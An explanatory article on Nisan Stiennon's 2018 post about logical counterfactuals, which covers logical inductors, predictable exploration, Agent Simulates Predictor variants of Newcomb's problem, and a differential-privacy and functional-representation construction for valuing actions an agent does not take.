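# Nisan Stiennon's "Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy"

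## The problem of judging an action the agent will not take

"Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy" is a post about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its actions. Nisan Stiennon published it on 4 February 2018, after discussions with the researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant and a discussion group called MIRIchi. Stiennon proposes that an agent judge an action it will not take by the beliefs it held early in its reasoning, before it could predict its own choice. The agent then adds what it has learned since, filtered to reveal nothing about which action the agent takes. The post now opens with Stiennon's warning that it has major flaws, and a replacement followed in September 2018.

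### Why the other option is hard to evaluate

The usual way to make a good decision is to list the possible actions, work out how much utility (a number for how good an outcome is) each would bring, and take the one that brings the most. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that the second step is harder than it looks. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, the program has to describe a world in which it takes that action instead, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to construct that description.

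*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with two characters. Alexei stands outside his universe and treats it as a function, so he can compare the results of different inputs and pick the best. Emmy is part of her environment, and her action is a fact about it. Since she only ever takes one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is "better than the rest".

For a computer program, the problem is a logical one, because the source code mathematically determines the output. If the program in fact outputs 1, then "this program outputs 2" is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and chance could not have made it true. A logical counterfactual states what would follow if such a logically false sentence were true. An agent can treat every option as open until it reasons well enough to predict its own output. It then knows that taking any other option is logically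 impossible, but it must still work out what those options would have earned.

Ordinary "if… then" gives the wrong answers here, because in classical logic a false sentence implies everything. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *5-and-10* describes the standard example, an algorithm that must choose between $5 and $10. It looks for true sentences of the form "if I choose X, my utility is y" and takes the X with the highest y. Suppose it first concludes that it will never choose $5. Then "if I choose $5, my utility is y" is true for every y, however large, so the algorithm ranks $5 as the best choice. Whether a particular algorithm makes this mistake depends on how much it can deduce about itself.

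Conditional probability looks like a better tool. The agent asks how likely an outcome is given that it takes action a, which means dividing the probability of the outcome and the action together by the probability of the action:

P(outcome | A = a) = P(outcome and A = a) / P(A = a)

If the agent is certain it will not take the action, the denominator is zero and the expression has no value. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the expression has a value, but it may not be a sensible one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had corrupted it. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably corrupted and would pay a lot to be reset. The agent therefore rates the best action as bad, even though taking that action would not cause the corruption.

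### A market in logical sentences

To use conditional probability, the agent must be uncertain about its own output, which is a logical fact. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit would be much less sure of it.

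Their remedy is the logical inductor, an algorithm that gives every logical sentence a probability and revises it in stages. They describe it as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence at stage n, written P_n, so traders can buy or sell a share for 50 cents when P_n of its sentence is 0.5. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly establishes which sentences are true.

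In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give a shorter account of the condition that makes such a market a logical inductor. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no efficient betting strategy) can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues also report that for any such theorem prover, some computable market meets this condition.

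Suppose nobody has an efficient way to guess distant digits of π, and the market keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 8 cents. About one share in ten pays a dollar, so a trader who buys every time gains 2 cents a share on average, and with careful budgeting its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price has to approach 10 cents. The same requirement gives it reasonable beliefs about the outputs of long computations and about its own prices, which is why it appealed to people who wanted to model an agent thinking about itself. But the guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

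A logical inductor only has beliefs. The obvious way to turn one into an agent is to have it take, at stage n, the action with the highest conditional expected utility. With A_n for the action, U_n for the utility and E_n for the inductor's expected value at stage n, the rule is:

A_n = the action a for which E_n[U_n | A_n = a] is highest

### Bets that nobody has to pay

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this rule can fail on an easy choice. The agent outputs 5 or 10 and its utility is the output divided by 10, so 5 earns 0.5 and 10 earns 1. One would like to prove that the agent ends up choosing 10, but Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which it ends up choosing 5.

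The construction uses a single trader that starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that take effect only if the agent performs a stated action. A trader can build such a contract from ordinary shares. To bet at a price of p that the utility is 1 given that the agent takes 10, the trader buys one share in "the agent takes 10 and the utility is 1" and sells p shares in "the agent takes 10". If the agent takes 5, all of these shares are worthless, so neither side owes anything.

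The rich trader uses bets of this kind to hold the expected utility of 5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and the expected utility of 10 at about 0, which is far too low. The agent compares the two and takes 5. This settles the bets on 5, which the trader priced correctly, and cancels the bets on 10, on which the trader would have lost heavily if the agent had taken 10 even once. The trader keeps its money and does the same in the next round. Traders with more accurate beliefs have too little money to shift the price. Because the false belief about 10 keeps the agent from taking 10, the belief is never tested.

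The example shows that a bad logical inductor exists, which is weaker than showing that most logical inductors would behave this way. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat defended the worst-case approach, arguing that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse more precisely. He also pointed out that an inductor gets the 5-and-10 problem right if it respects simple logical relations and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved, because the link between taking 10 and earning 1 is easy to prove. But the example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. I think the objection to the example is much weaker for those problems, because the agent gets no experience of actions it doesn't take.

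### Exploration

The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at rare, pseudorandom times to get evidence about the results. In Garrabrant's version, the agent first looks at the market's probabilities for its own action. If the probability that it takes 5 is below some small number ε, it takes 5. If the probability that it takes 10 is below ε, it takes 10. If neither condition holds, it compares expected utilities.

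Under this rule, if the price of "the agent takes 10" drops below ε, the agent takes 10, and whoever bought the share at that price collects a dollar. Traders learn to buy when the price gets that low, which pushes it back up. The price hovers around ε, and the agent explores in about a fraction ε of cases, at times that no efficient trader can reliably predict. On those occasions the rich trader's bets on 10 take effect and it has to pay. Garrabrant reports that the agent now converges to choosing 10 in all but a fraction ε of cases.

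William_S, a reader of the post, asked whether the actions had to happen, or whether one could instead add traders with enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above ε. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader would still lose no money, because a bet on an action that never occurs is void, whatever probability the market gave the action.

An agent that explores while making many decisions will sometimes do something disastrous on purpose, but Garrabrant considered another defect more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule fired. These two routes may differ in how long they take to compute and, above all, in how easily someone else can predict them. The difference matters a great deal when the payoff depends on a prediction of the action, and not just on the action itself.

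### Newcomb's problem and a predictor the agent can outthink

The classic case of a payoff that depends on a prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the usual version in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A predictor sets out two opaque boxes. The first holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second holds $1,000. The player may take only the first box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, which has never been wrong, has already predicted the player's choice and put the million in the first box only if it expected one-boxing.

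| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Player two-boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing earns 1,000 more. But with a reliable predictor, the agent can reach only the top left and bottom right cells, and the top left is far better. Soares and Fallenstein analyse the same conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If one program assumes that the other cooperates with a fixed probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. But because the programs are identical, one can't cooperate while the other defects, and holding p fixed ignores this logical connection between their actions.

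In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, later known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which extra computing power hurts the agent. He had distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others were already discussing. The predictor works from a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, without running the agent's program in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it learns the prediction, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating the agent, so it leaves the first box empty.

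Vladimir Slepnev formalized it in 2011. In his version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms, which can prove that the agent's axioms are sound. If the predictor fills the box, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields 1,001,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields 1,000 and no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this in advance. Some readers thought the stronger axioms gave the predictor an unfair advantage.

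Stiennon's version avoids that complaint, because the agent and the predictor use the same logical inductor and the predictor merely stops one stage earlier. With action 1 for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing, the payoff is:

U_n = 1,000,000 × P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) + 1,000 if A_n = 2

The predictor now pays out the million in proportion to the probability it gives one-boxing, so a probability of one half pays 500,000. The agent reasons up to stage n, so it can calculate P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) exactly before it acts.

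Ideally the agent would one-box, the predictor would expect it to, and the agent would estimate one-boxing at about 1,000,000 and two-boxing at about 1,000. Ordinary exploration makes the second estimate far too high. Suppose the agent has settled into one-boxing and two-boxes one time in a million to explore. The predictor can't tell which rounds are exploratory, so it always gives one-boxing a probability of 0.999999 and pays 999,999. The agent gets 999,999 in a normal round and another 1,000 in an exploratory round, for a total of 1,000,999. It therefore estimates one-boxing at about 1,000,000 and two-boxing at about 1,001,000.

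So the agent starts to two-box. The predictor learns from the same history and comes to expect this, and its probability for one-boxing falls to about one in a million. The agent now receives 1,001 a round. Its rare exploratory one-boxing earns 1, so it has no reason from experience to go back. The data favoured two-boxing by 1,000 at every point, yet following the data cost the agent nearly a million. None of its estimates was false. Two-boxing did earn 1,001,000 when the predictor couldn't foresee it, but the agent could learn little from those payoffs about what habitual two-boxing would earn.

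The same failure can occur when the predictor is no weaker than the agent. Garrabrant had already found it with a predictor whose beliefs are exactly the agent's own. The agent again outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000. An agent that reliably takes 5 gets about 0.105, and one that reliably takes 10 gets about 0.010. But an agent that takes 10 when it was expected to take 5 gets about 0.110, so the exploring agent drifts towards 10 and loses most of the utility it could have had.

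Later work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, suggests that the problem isn't limited to logical inductors. Oesterheld, Skalse and their co-authors proved that common value-based learners, which estimate how much each action is worth, can converge to a policy only if it is "ratifiable", meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable when the predictor can't foresee exploration, because an agent known to one-box would gain 1,000 by unexpectedly two-boxing. Stiennon's first change was to settle exploration early enough for the predictor to anticipate it, which would remove this gain.

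## Exploring early and adding later knowledge

The idea of making exploration foreseeable came from Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017), which proposed it so that the agent could learn what an action earns when others expect it. Garrabrant had already noted that the agent learns the right lesson if the predictor is strong enough to foresee exploration. When the agent explores by taking 5, such a predictor expects 5, and the agent collects the large reward for being predicted to take it. Demski's approach doesn't need an unusually strong predictor because it makes exploration easier to foresee.

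### Keeping the agent from foreseeing its own exploration

Demski raises two objections to the obvious method, which is to explore at times that follow a simple pattern. One is that the agent can predict the pattern. If it explores every thousandth round, then in the other 999 it knows that it won't explore, so it gives the action it doesn't favour a probability of almost zero. Conditioning on that action then becomes unreliable again. The agent remembers what happened in round 1,000, but its conditional beliefs in round 1,001 need not reflect that memory.

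The other objection concerns games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who foresees exploratory cooperation can defect, so the agent learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome. Demski suggests exploring over policies, which are rules for turning beliefs into actions. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent who foresees this has a reason to cooperate. Demski admits that some simpler agents would defect against NicerBot anyway, and that a shrewd one might defect to hold out for a more generous policy. Stiennon's proposal explores over single actions, which Demski thinks suits problems where one fixed action is best, but not games in which the agent should randomize.

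Demski has an earlier stage of the logical inductor make the decision so that the agent can't foresee its own exploration. That stage explores by the ordinary rule, so it can't predict when exploration will happen, and its conditional probabilities remain usable. A predictor that reasons for longer can calculate the early stage's beliefs and so tell whether the agent will explore. But an agent that stops thinking early is less intelligent, so Demski lets the early stage choose only a policy for using later beliefs, an approach he developed in *policy selection solves most problems*. Stiennon instead leaves the decision to the late stage and uses the early stage to judge the actions that the agent doesn't expect to take.

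Both approaches need an early stage that has sensible beliefs but can't yet predict the agent's action. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that such a stage probably exists for logical inductors, but not for agents that decide by searching for proofs. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it can prove, from stronger axioms than the agent's, that the agent one-boxes. To see that it should stop thinking and one-box now, the agent would have to prove both that the predictor can still foresee its action and that the predictor's proofs are reliable. Without the second proof, it couldn't rule out getting the money from both boxes. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any one proof length is short enough for the first task and long enough for the second. The problem is easier for a logical inductor, which can learn to trust a stronger system's results without proving that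 system sound.

### Stiennon's exploration rule

Stiennon's agent uses a stage k that comes long before stage n, and two small positive numbers, ε and δ. Its rule has four lines:

1. explore is the sentence "P_k(explore) < ε".
2. pick = 1 if P_k(pick = 1) < 1/2, and pick = 2 otherwise.
3. If P_n(A_n = a) < δ, then E_n[U_n | A_n = a] is replaced by E_k[U_n | A_n = a and explore].
4. A_n = pick if explore is true. Otherwise, A_n is the action a with the highest E_n[U_n | A_n = a].

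The first line uses a sentence about its own probability to decide whether the agent explores. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probability for this kind of sentence approaches the threshold the sentence mentions. Their example is the claim that a brain scanner, at ten tomorrow morning, will find that a person gives this same claim a probability below 80%. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, the scanner will find a high probability and the claim will be false, but if they become confident that it is false, it will be true. The person's belief ends up so close to 80% that nobody can easily tell which side it will fall on.

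With a threshold of ε, the market at stage k prices explore at almost exactly ε. If the share of rounds in which explore is true converges, it also converges to ε. Anyone who can calculate P_k(explore) precisely enough can determine whether the agent explores in a given round. That calculation may take a long time, which is why k must be so much earlier than n.

The second line works like a fair coin toss between the two actions. If the toss is independent of the decision to explore, the agent explores each action in about ε/2 of all rounds. The two definitions don't guarantee this. In principle, pick could be 1 in nearly every round where explore is true, and the agent would then learn almost nothing about two-boxing. Stiennon says the agent one-boxes "under reasonable assumptions", and independence has to be one of them.

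The third line supplies the logical counterfactuals. At stage n, the agent uses everything it knows to value the action it expects to take. If it gives an action a probability below δ, it instead uses what it expected, at the earlier stage k, to earn by taking that action in an exploratory round.

Suppose an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor is used to one-boxing. At stage n, it is nearly certain that it will one-box and correctly values this at about 1,000,000. For two-boxing, it uses the estimate from stage k. In a round where the agent two-boxes to explore, the predictor, working at stage n−1, can calculate that explore is true and that pick is 2. It gives one-boxing a probability near zero and leaves the first box almost empty, so the agent gets about 1,000. The agent therefore values two-boxing at about 1,000, instead of the roughly 1,001,000 it estimated under ordinary exploration,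 and keeps one-boxing.

An agent that is used to two-boxing will switch to one-boxing. It values two-boxing at about 1,000, which is what it has been getting. When it one-boxes to explore, the predictor foresees this and pays about 1,000,000, so one-boxing looks far better.

Exploration lowers the agent's average payoff under this rule. If ε is 1%, the agent explores two-boxing in about one round in 200 and gets 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, an average loss of about 5,000 a round. A smaller ε reduces the loss but gives the agent less evidence.

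### A problem that needs later knowledge

The third line has a more serious weakness, because it ignores everything the agent has learned since stage k about the payoff of an unlikely action. Stiennon shows this by adding a bonus to the problem:

U_n = 1,000,000 × P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) + 1,000 if A_n = 2 + 1,000,000 if A_n = 2 and X is true

X is the sentence "P_{n−1}(X) < 1/2", which is built like explore but with a threshold of one half and a later stage. The predictor works at stage n−1 and can only assign X a probability of about one half. One stage later, the agent can calculate P_{n−1}(X) and check whether it is below one half. X therefore acts like a coin that lands after the predictor predicts and before the agent acts.

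The agent should two-box exactly when the coin sentence X is true. The predictor can learn that the agent does this, but it doesn't know whether X is true, so it gives one-boxing a probability of one half and pays 500,000 in every round. When X is false, the agent one-boxes and gets 500,000. When X is true, it two-boxes and gets 500,000 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,501,000. It averages 1,000,500, slightly more than the 1,000,000 it would get by one-boxing every time.

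Under Stiennon's rule, the agent can't two-box exactly when X is true. Suppose it did, that the predictor knew this, and that exploration was rare enough to ignore in the totals. In a round where X is false, the agent expects to one-box and values that at 500,000. To value two-boxing, it goes back to stage k, where it considered an exploratory round that the predictor would foresee. The first box would then be empty, and the agent would get 1,000. But at stage k the agent gave X a probability of one half, so it also counted half of the bonus, which is 500,000. The total for two-boxing is 501,000, which is 1,000 more than for one-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes although X is false, which contradicts the assumption.

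At stage n the agent knows that X is false and that there will be no bonus. It still makes the mistake because the rule uses only the agent's old beliefs about two-boxing.

Despite the contradiction, the agent can behave consistently by one-boxing in every round. The predictor then pays 1,000,000, the stage-k estimate for two-boxing is always 501,000, and the agent never has a reason to change. With Stiennon's numbers, this costs the agent only 500 a round on average, but the loss can be much larger. If the bonus were 1,900,000, the stage-k estimate would be 951,000, and the agent could still one-box every time and get 1,000,000 a round, while two-boxing exactly when X is true would earn it an average of 1,450,500.

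### Combining the two stages

To repair the rule, Stiennon splits the early estimate into one part for each possible value x of the coin sentence. By the ordinary laws of probability:

E_k[U | A = a, explore] = sum over x of E_k[U | A = a, explore, X = x] × P_k(X = x | A = a, explore)

If X is independent of the action in exploratory rounds, knowing the action doesn't change the probability of X. The condition A = a can then be left out of the last factor. Stiennon also replaces the stage-k probability there with the stage-n probability:

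E_n[U | A = a] = sum over x of E_k[U | A = a, explore, X = x] × P_n(X = x | explore)

The first factor comes from stage k, when the agent couldn't yet predict its action and could sensibly ask what each action would earn if X were true and if X were false. The second factor comes from stage n, when the agent knows whether X is true. As before, the agent uses this formula only for an action whose probability at stage n is below δ.

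When X is false, the formula puts all the weight on the case without a bonus. Two-boxing is then worth 1,000, and the agent prefers the 500,000 it expects from one-boxing. When X is true, the agent expects to two-box and values two-boxing at 1,501,000. The formula now applies to one-boxing, which earns 1,000,000 in an exploratory round because the predictor foresees it.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Agent's choice |
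|---|---|---|---|
| X false, original rule | 500,000 | 501,000 | two-box |
| X false, repaired rule | 500,000 | 1,000 | one-box |
| X true, either rule | 1,000,000 | 1,501,000 | two-box |

The repaired rule removes the contradiction and also rules out one-boxing in every round. An agent that always one-boxed would still get 1,000,000 each time, but whenever X was true the formula would assign two-boxing a value of 1,001,000, and the agent would switch. Always two-boxing fails as well, because when X is false it earns 1,000 and the formula assigns one-boxing a value of 1,000,000. An agent that two-boxed only when X was false would want to change its action in both cases. Of the four ways to respond to the coin, this leaves only the best one, which is to two-box when X is true and one-box when X is false.

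Stiennon describes the repaired estimate as unbiased and more accurate than the old one. A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues supports the claim that it is unbiased. They proved that, in the long run, a logical inductor's probability for a sentence approximately equals the probability it expects to give that sentence later. At stage k, the agent should therefore expect later knowledge to move its estimate up as much as down. Under the formula, two-boxing is worth 1,000 when X is false and 1,001,000 when X is true. These values average 501,000, which equals the original estimate.

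The condition that the agent is exploring matters for the early estimates because, in ordinary rounds, the action depends entirely on X. The agent two-boxes only when X is true. If it estimated the value of two-boxing at stage k from all rounds, X would be true in nearly all the two-boxing cases, and the estimate would be about 1,501,000. In exploratory rounds, pick determines the action, and pick depends only on beliefs at stage k, when the agent can't tell how X will turn out, so the early estimates cover both actions with both values of X.

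The same condition causes trouble in the last factor, P_n(X = x | explore). In most rounds, the agent knows by stage n that explore is false, so conditioning on explore means dividing by a probability near zero, which the proposal was meant to avoid. The summary at the top of Stiennon's post gives a safer version of the formula that omits this condition and uses the agent's actual stage-n probability for X, which is close to 0 or 1. Dropping the condition is harmless here as long as exploration and the coin sentence are unrelated.

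The coin sentence works in the formula because it affects the payoff but gives no information about which action the agent explores. Other facts that the agent learns between stages k and n may give information about both the payoff and the explored action, so the formula can't use them as they are.

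## Building a variable that reveals nothing about the action

The predictor's forecast is one such fact. Suppose the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor is used to one-boxing and has calculated by stage n that the predictor expects it to one-box. If the formula treated this forecast like the coin sentence, it would hold the forecast fixed while the action varied, and two-boxing would appear to earn 1,001,000, as it did under ordinary exploration. The formula requires X to be independent of the action in exploratory rounds, but the forecast is almost a copy of the action.

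Stiennon proposes finding a variable Y that is independent of the action A but keeps as much of X as possible, then using Y in place of X in the formula that mixes stage k and stage n. Stiennon treats the search for Y as a problem in differential privacy.

### Differential privacy and perfect privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, describe a release mechanism that takes a dataset x and produces a partly random output. The mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs:

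P(output in S | x′) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | x)

This ε is unrelated to the exploration rate. A simple mechanism of this kind flips each person's yes-or-no answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). If ε is about 1.1, e^ε is 3 and the mechanism flips one answer in four. A person who answered yes is then three times as likely to have a published "yes" as a person who answered no. If ε is 0, the mechanism flips half of the answers and the output is pure noise.

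For Stiennon's agent, the action is the secret and Y is the output. With ε at 0, each value of Y must have the same probability under every action, so Y is independent of A. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, make the same connection using mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. If the inequality holds for all pairs of datasets, not just those that differ in one record, the mutual information between the output and the secret is at most ε.

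Information theorists call the case of zero disclosure perfect privacy. Bailie and Gong note that a differentially private mechanism can achieve it only by releasing pure noise, because the dataset is both the secret and the useful data. In Stiennon's problem, the secret is A and the useful data is X, so Y can be independent of A and still informative about X. Rassouli and Gündüz study this kind of problem, publishing useful data without disclosing anything about a correlated secret, in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017).

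The name "differential privacy" fits Stiennon's problem only loosely. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) classes differential privacy as a causal property, because it concerns how the output would change if someone changed the mechanism's input. Stiennon requires only that Y be statistically independent of the action under the probabilities at stage k, given that the agent is exploring. This leaves open what would happen to Y if the agent acted differently.

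### Why Y has to depend on the action

Stiennon describes Y as a function of X and independent randomness, but the construction in the post also uses A. The difference matters even in the simplest case. Take an example that isn't in the post, in which A and X have two values each, the agent explores both actions equally often, and X is more often 1 under action 2:

- P(X = 1 | A = 1) = 0.3
- P(X = 1 | A = 2) = 0.6

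Suppose Y depends on X alone, and some value y occurs with probability q₁ when X is 1 and q₀ when X is 0. Then:

P(Y = y | A = 1) = 0.3q₁ + 0.7q₀

P(Y = y | A = 2) = 0.6q₁ + 0.4q₀

Independence requires these to be equal, which happens only if q₁ = q₀. Then y is equally likely whatever X is, so Y carries no information about X. Asoodeh and colleagues proved that the same is true of any two dependent binary variables.

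The obstacle is smaller when X has more values than A. Rassouli and Gündüz give an example with a two-valued secret and four-valued useful data containing 1.75 bits. The best release computed from the useful data alone keeps about 0.9 bits. For correlated variables with a joint normal distribution, however, they found that a release can keep some information about the useful data only if the mechanism also takes the secret as an input.

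Zamani and Skoglund (2024) show in *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* that a mechanism that takes both inputs can release some information about the useful data unless the secret completely determines that data. The forecast alone falls under this exception, because in an exploratory round the action completely determines what the predictor expects. A Y built from the forecast therefore carries no information, so the formula falls back on the early estimate and correctly values two-boxing at about 1,000.

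Using A as an input causes the agent no practical difficulty, since by stage n it is nearly certain which action it will take.

### The functional representation lemma

Once Y may depend on A, a suitable Y always exists. This follows from the functional representation lemma, which Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, describe as a standard tool for analysing communication networks. In the notation used here, the lemma states that for any A and X there is a Y such that:

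- Y is independent of A, and
- A and Y together determine X.

One way to see why is to imagine two biased coins, one for each action. The first shows 1 with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.6. Someone tosses both without regard to the action, and Y is the pair of results. X is the result of the coin for the action the agent takes. Y is independent of the action A, X has the right probabilities under each action, and A and Y together determine X.

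So each value of Y lists a value of X for every action. The probabilities of X under each action fix how often each coin shows 1, but not how the two coins are related. They could be independent, agree as often as possible, or disagree as often as possible. Probability theorists call any joint distribution with these individual probabilities a coupling. *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* (Shkel and Yadav, 2023) uses the correspondence between choices of Y and couplings to study how simple Y can be.

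### How the construction works

Stiennon builds a coupling piece by piece:

1. For each action a and value x, find how much of the probability P(X = x | A = a) remains unassigned. Take the pair with the smallest positive remainder, and call that remainder m.
2. For every other action, choose any value of X that still has unassigned probability, and use a random event to split off a piece of size m.
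3. Combine these pieces into a new value of Y, then repeat with what is left.

Each new value of Y has probability m under every action, so Y is independent of A. For a given value of Y, each action goes with exactly one value of X, so A and Y together determine X.

Stiennon allows one repetition for each pair of an action and a value of X, or four in the example. Three are enough, because each repetition uses up at least one pair and the last uses up one pair for every action at once. In general, Y needs at most |A| × (|X| − 1) + 1 values, where |A| is the number of actions and |X| is the number of values of X. *New Privacy Mechanism Design With Direct Access to the Private Data* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2023) states the lemma with the same limit.

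A logical inductor has no source of randomness for the random event in step 2, so Stiennon uses a sentence that refers to its own probability, as in the exploration rule. Suppose the construction must split off 0.3 of the 0.6 probability that X is 1 under action 2. The sentence T is true if the agent takes action 2, X is 1, and the market at stage k gives T a probability below 0.3 conditional on action 2. This conditional probability settles near 0.3, which makes Y approximately independent of A. By stage n, the agent can calculate whether T is true.

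### Two versions of Y that give opposite answers

Step 2 allows any value of X that has probability left, and this freedom causes a problem. In the example, the smallest piece is the 0.3 probability that X = 1 under action 1. The construction can combine this piece with X = 1 under action 2, which gives the "matched" Y below, or with X = 0 under action 2, which gives the "crossed" Y.

| X under action 1 | X under action 2 | Probability, matched Y | Probability, crossed Y |
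|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Stiennon's original aim was to maximise I(X;Y|A), the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows the action. The argument in the post uses the identity

H(X|A) = I(X;Y|A) + H(X|A,Y)

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once A is known. The left side doesn't depend on Y, so I(X;Y|A) is highest when the last term is zero, which means that A and Y determine X. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't single out one Y. Both versions in the table reach the maximum of 0.93 bits, as would a Y made from two independent coins.

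Suppose the agent takes action 1 and finds that X is 1. To evaluate action 2, it holds Y fixed and looks up the value of X that Y lists for that action. The matched Y gives 1 and the crossed Y gives 0. If action 2 earned 1,000,000 when X was 1 and nothing otherwise, the agent would value it at 1,000,000 using the matched Y and at zero using the crossed Y.

The two versions of Y also differ when the agent takes action 1 and finds that X is 0. X would then be 1 under action 2 in 43% of cases according to the matched Y, and in 86% according to the crossed Y. Over all rounds, both versions make X equal to 1 under action 2 with probability 0.6, as they must. Exploration can't show which version is right, because the agent takes only one action in each round and never observes both entries in the list. A causal model could show which is right for a physical process, but Stiennon later observed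 in *counterfactuals thick and thin* that there is nothing comparable for logical uncertainty.

### Stiennon's first correction

In a comment on the post, Stiennon wrote that the theorem and examples work only if Y maximises I(X;Y), the information that Y gives about X to someone who doesn't know the action. In the two-action example, I(X;Y) is 0.69 bits for the matched Y and 0.09 bits for the crossed Y, so the corrected objective selects the matched Y.

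The difference depends on how often X varies with the action. When Y lists the same value for both actions, Y determines X. When the two values differ, X depends on the action, and since both actions are equally likely, one bit remains unknown. The values differ with probability 0.3 in the matched Y and 0.9 in the crossed Y, so on average they leave 0.3 and 0.9 of X's 0.99 bits unknown. The corrected objective therefore favours a Y under which changing the action changes X as rarely as possible.

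*Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much of X must remain unknown given any Y of this kind. For these probabilities the bound is exactly 0.3 bits. The matched Y attains it, so no other Y of this kind does better here.

Stiennon's own coin-sentence problem also needs the correction. In exploratory rounds the coin sentence X is true half the time under either action, so the obvious choice is to let Y equal X. But the construction also permits a crossed Y, which has the same value for "one-box and X false" as for "two-box and X true". Suppose X is false and the agent expects to one-box and receive 500,000. To evaluate two-boxing, it holds the crossed Y fixed, which makes X true, so it counts the bonus and calculates a payoff of 1,001,000. It therefore two-boxes even though X is false, which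 is the contradiction the repaired rule was meant to remove. Both versions of Y score 1 bit under the original objective. Under the corrected objective, the obvious Y still scores 1 bit but the crossed Y scores zero.

Later results in information theory show that the corrected objective loses little of the information in X when X is large. Any Y that is independent of the action must lose at least I(A;X) bits, the amount that X reveals about the action. Li and El Gamal proved that the best Y loses at most I(A;X) + log₂(I(A;X) + 1) + 4 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) lowered this limit to I(A;X) + log₂(I(A;X) + 2) + 1. With two actions, I(A;X) is at most 1 bit, so the best Y loses fewer than 3.6 bits even if X records thousands of sentences. But mutual information weights every bit equally, and the payoff could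 depend on the few bits that are lost.

### Why the choice of X matters

Stiennon also concedes in a comment that the choice of X is "doing a lot of work", and that making X rich enough is not sufficient. In the post, X records which sentences on a list of informative ones are true. The comment doesn't explain why a longer list wouldn't be enough, but one reason follows from the definition of mutual information.

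There are two ways to add up the information that Y gives about A and X together. One can count what Y reveals about A, and then what it reveals about X once A is known. Or one can start with X and then add what Y reveals about A:

I(A;Y) + I(X;Y|A) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y|X)

Because Y is independent of A, the first term is zero:

I(X;Y|A) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y|X)

The left side is the original objective, and the first term on the right is the corrected one. They differ by I(A;Y|X), which is what Y reveals about the action to someone who already knows X. In the two-action example, this is 0.23 bits for the matched Y and 0.83 bits for the crossed Y, so the crossed Y's extra information about the action makes up for its having less information about X.

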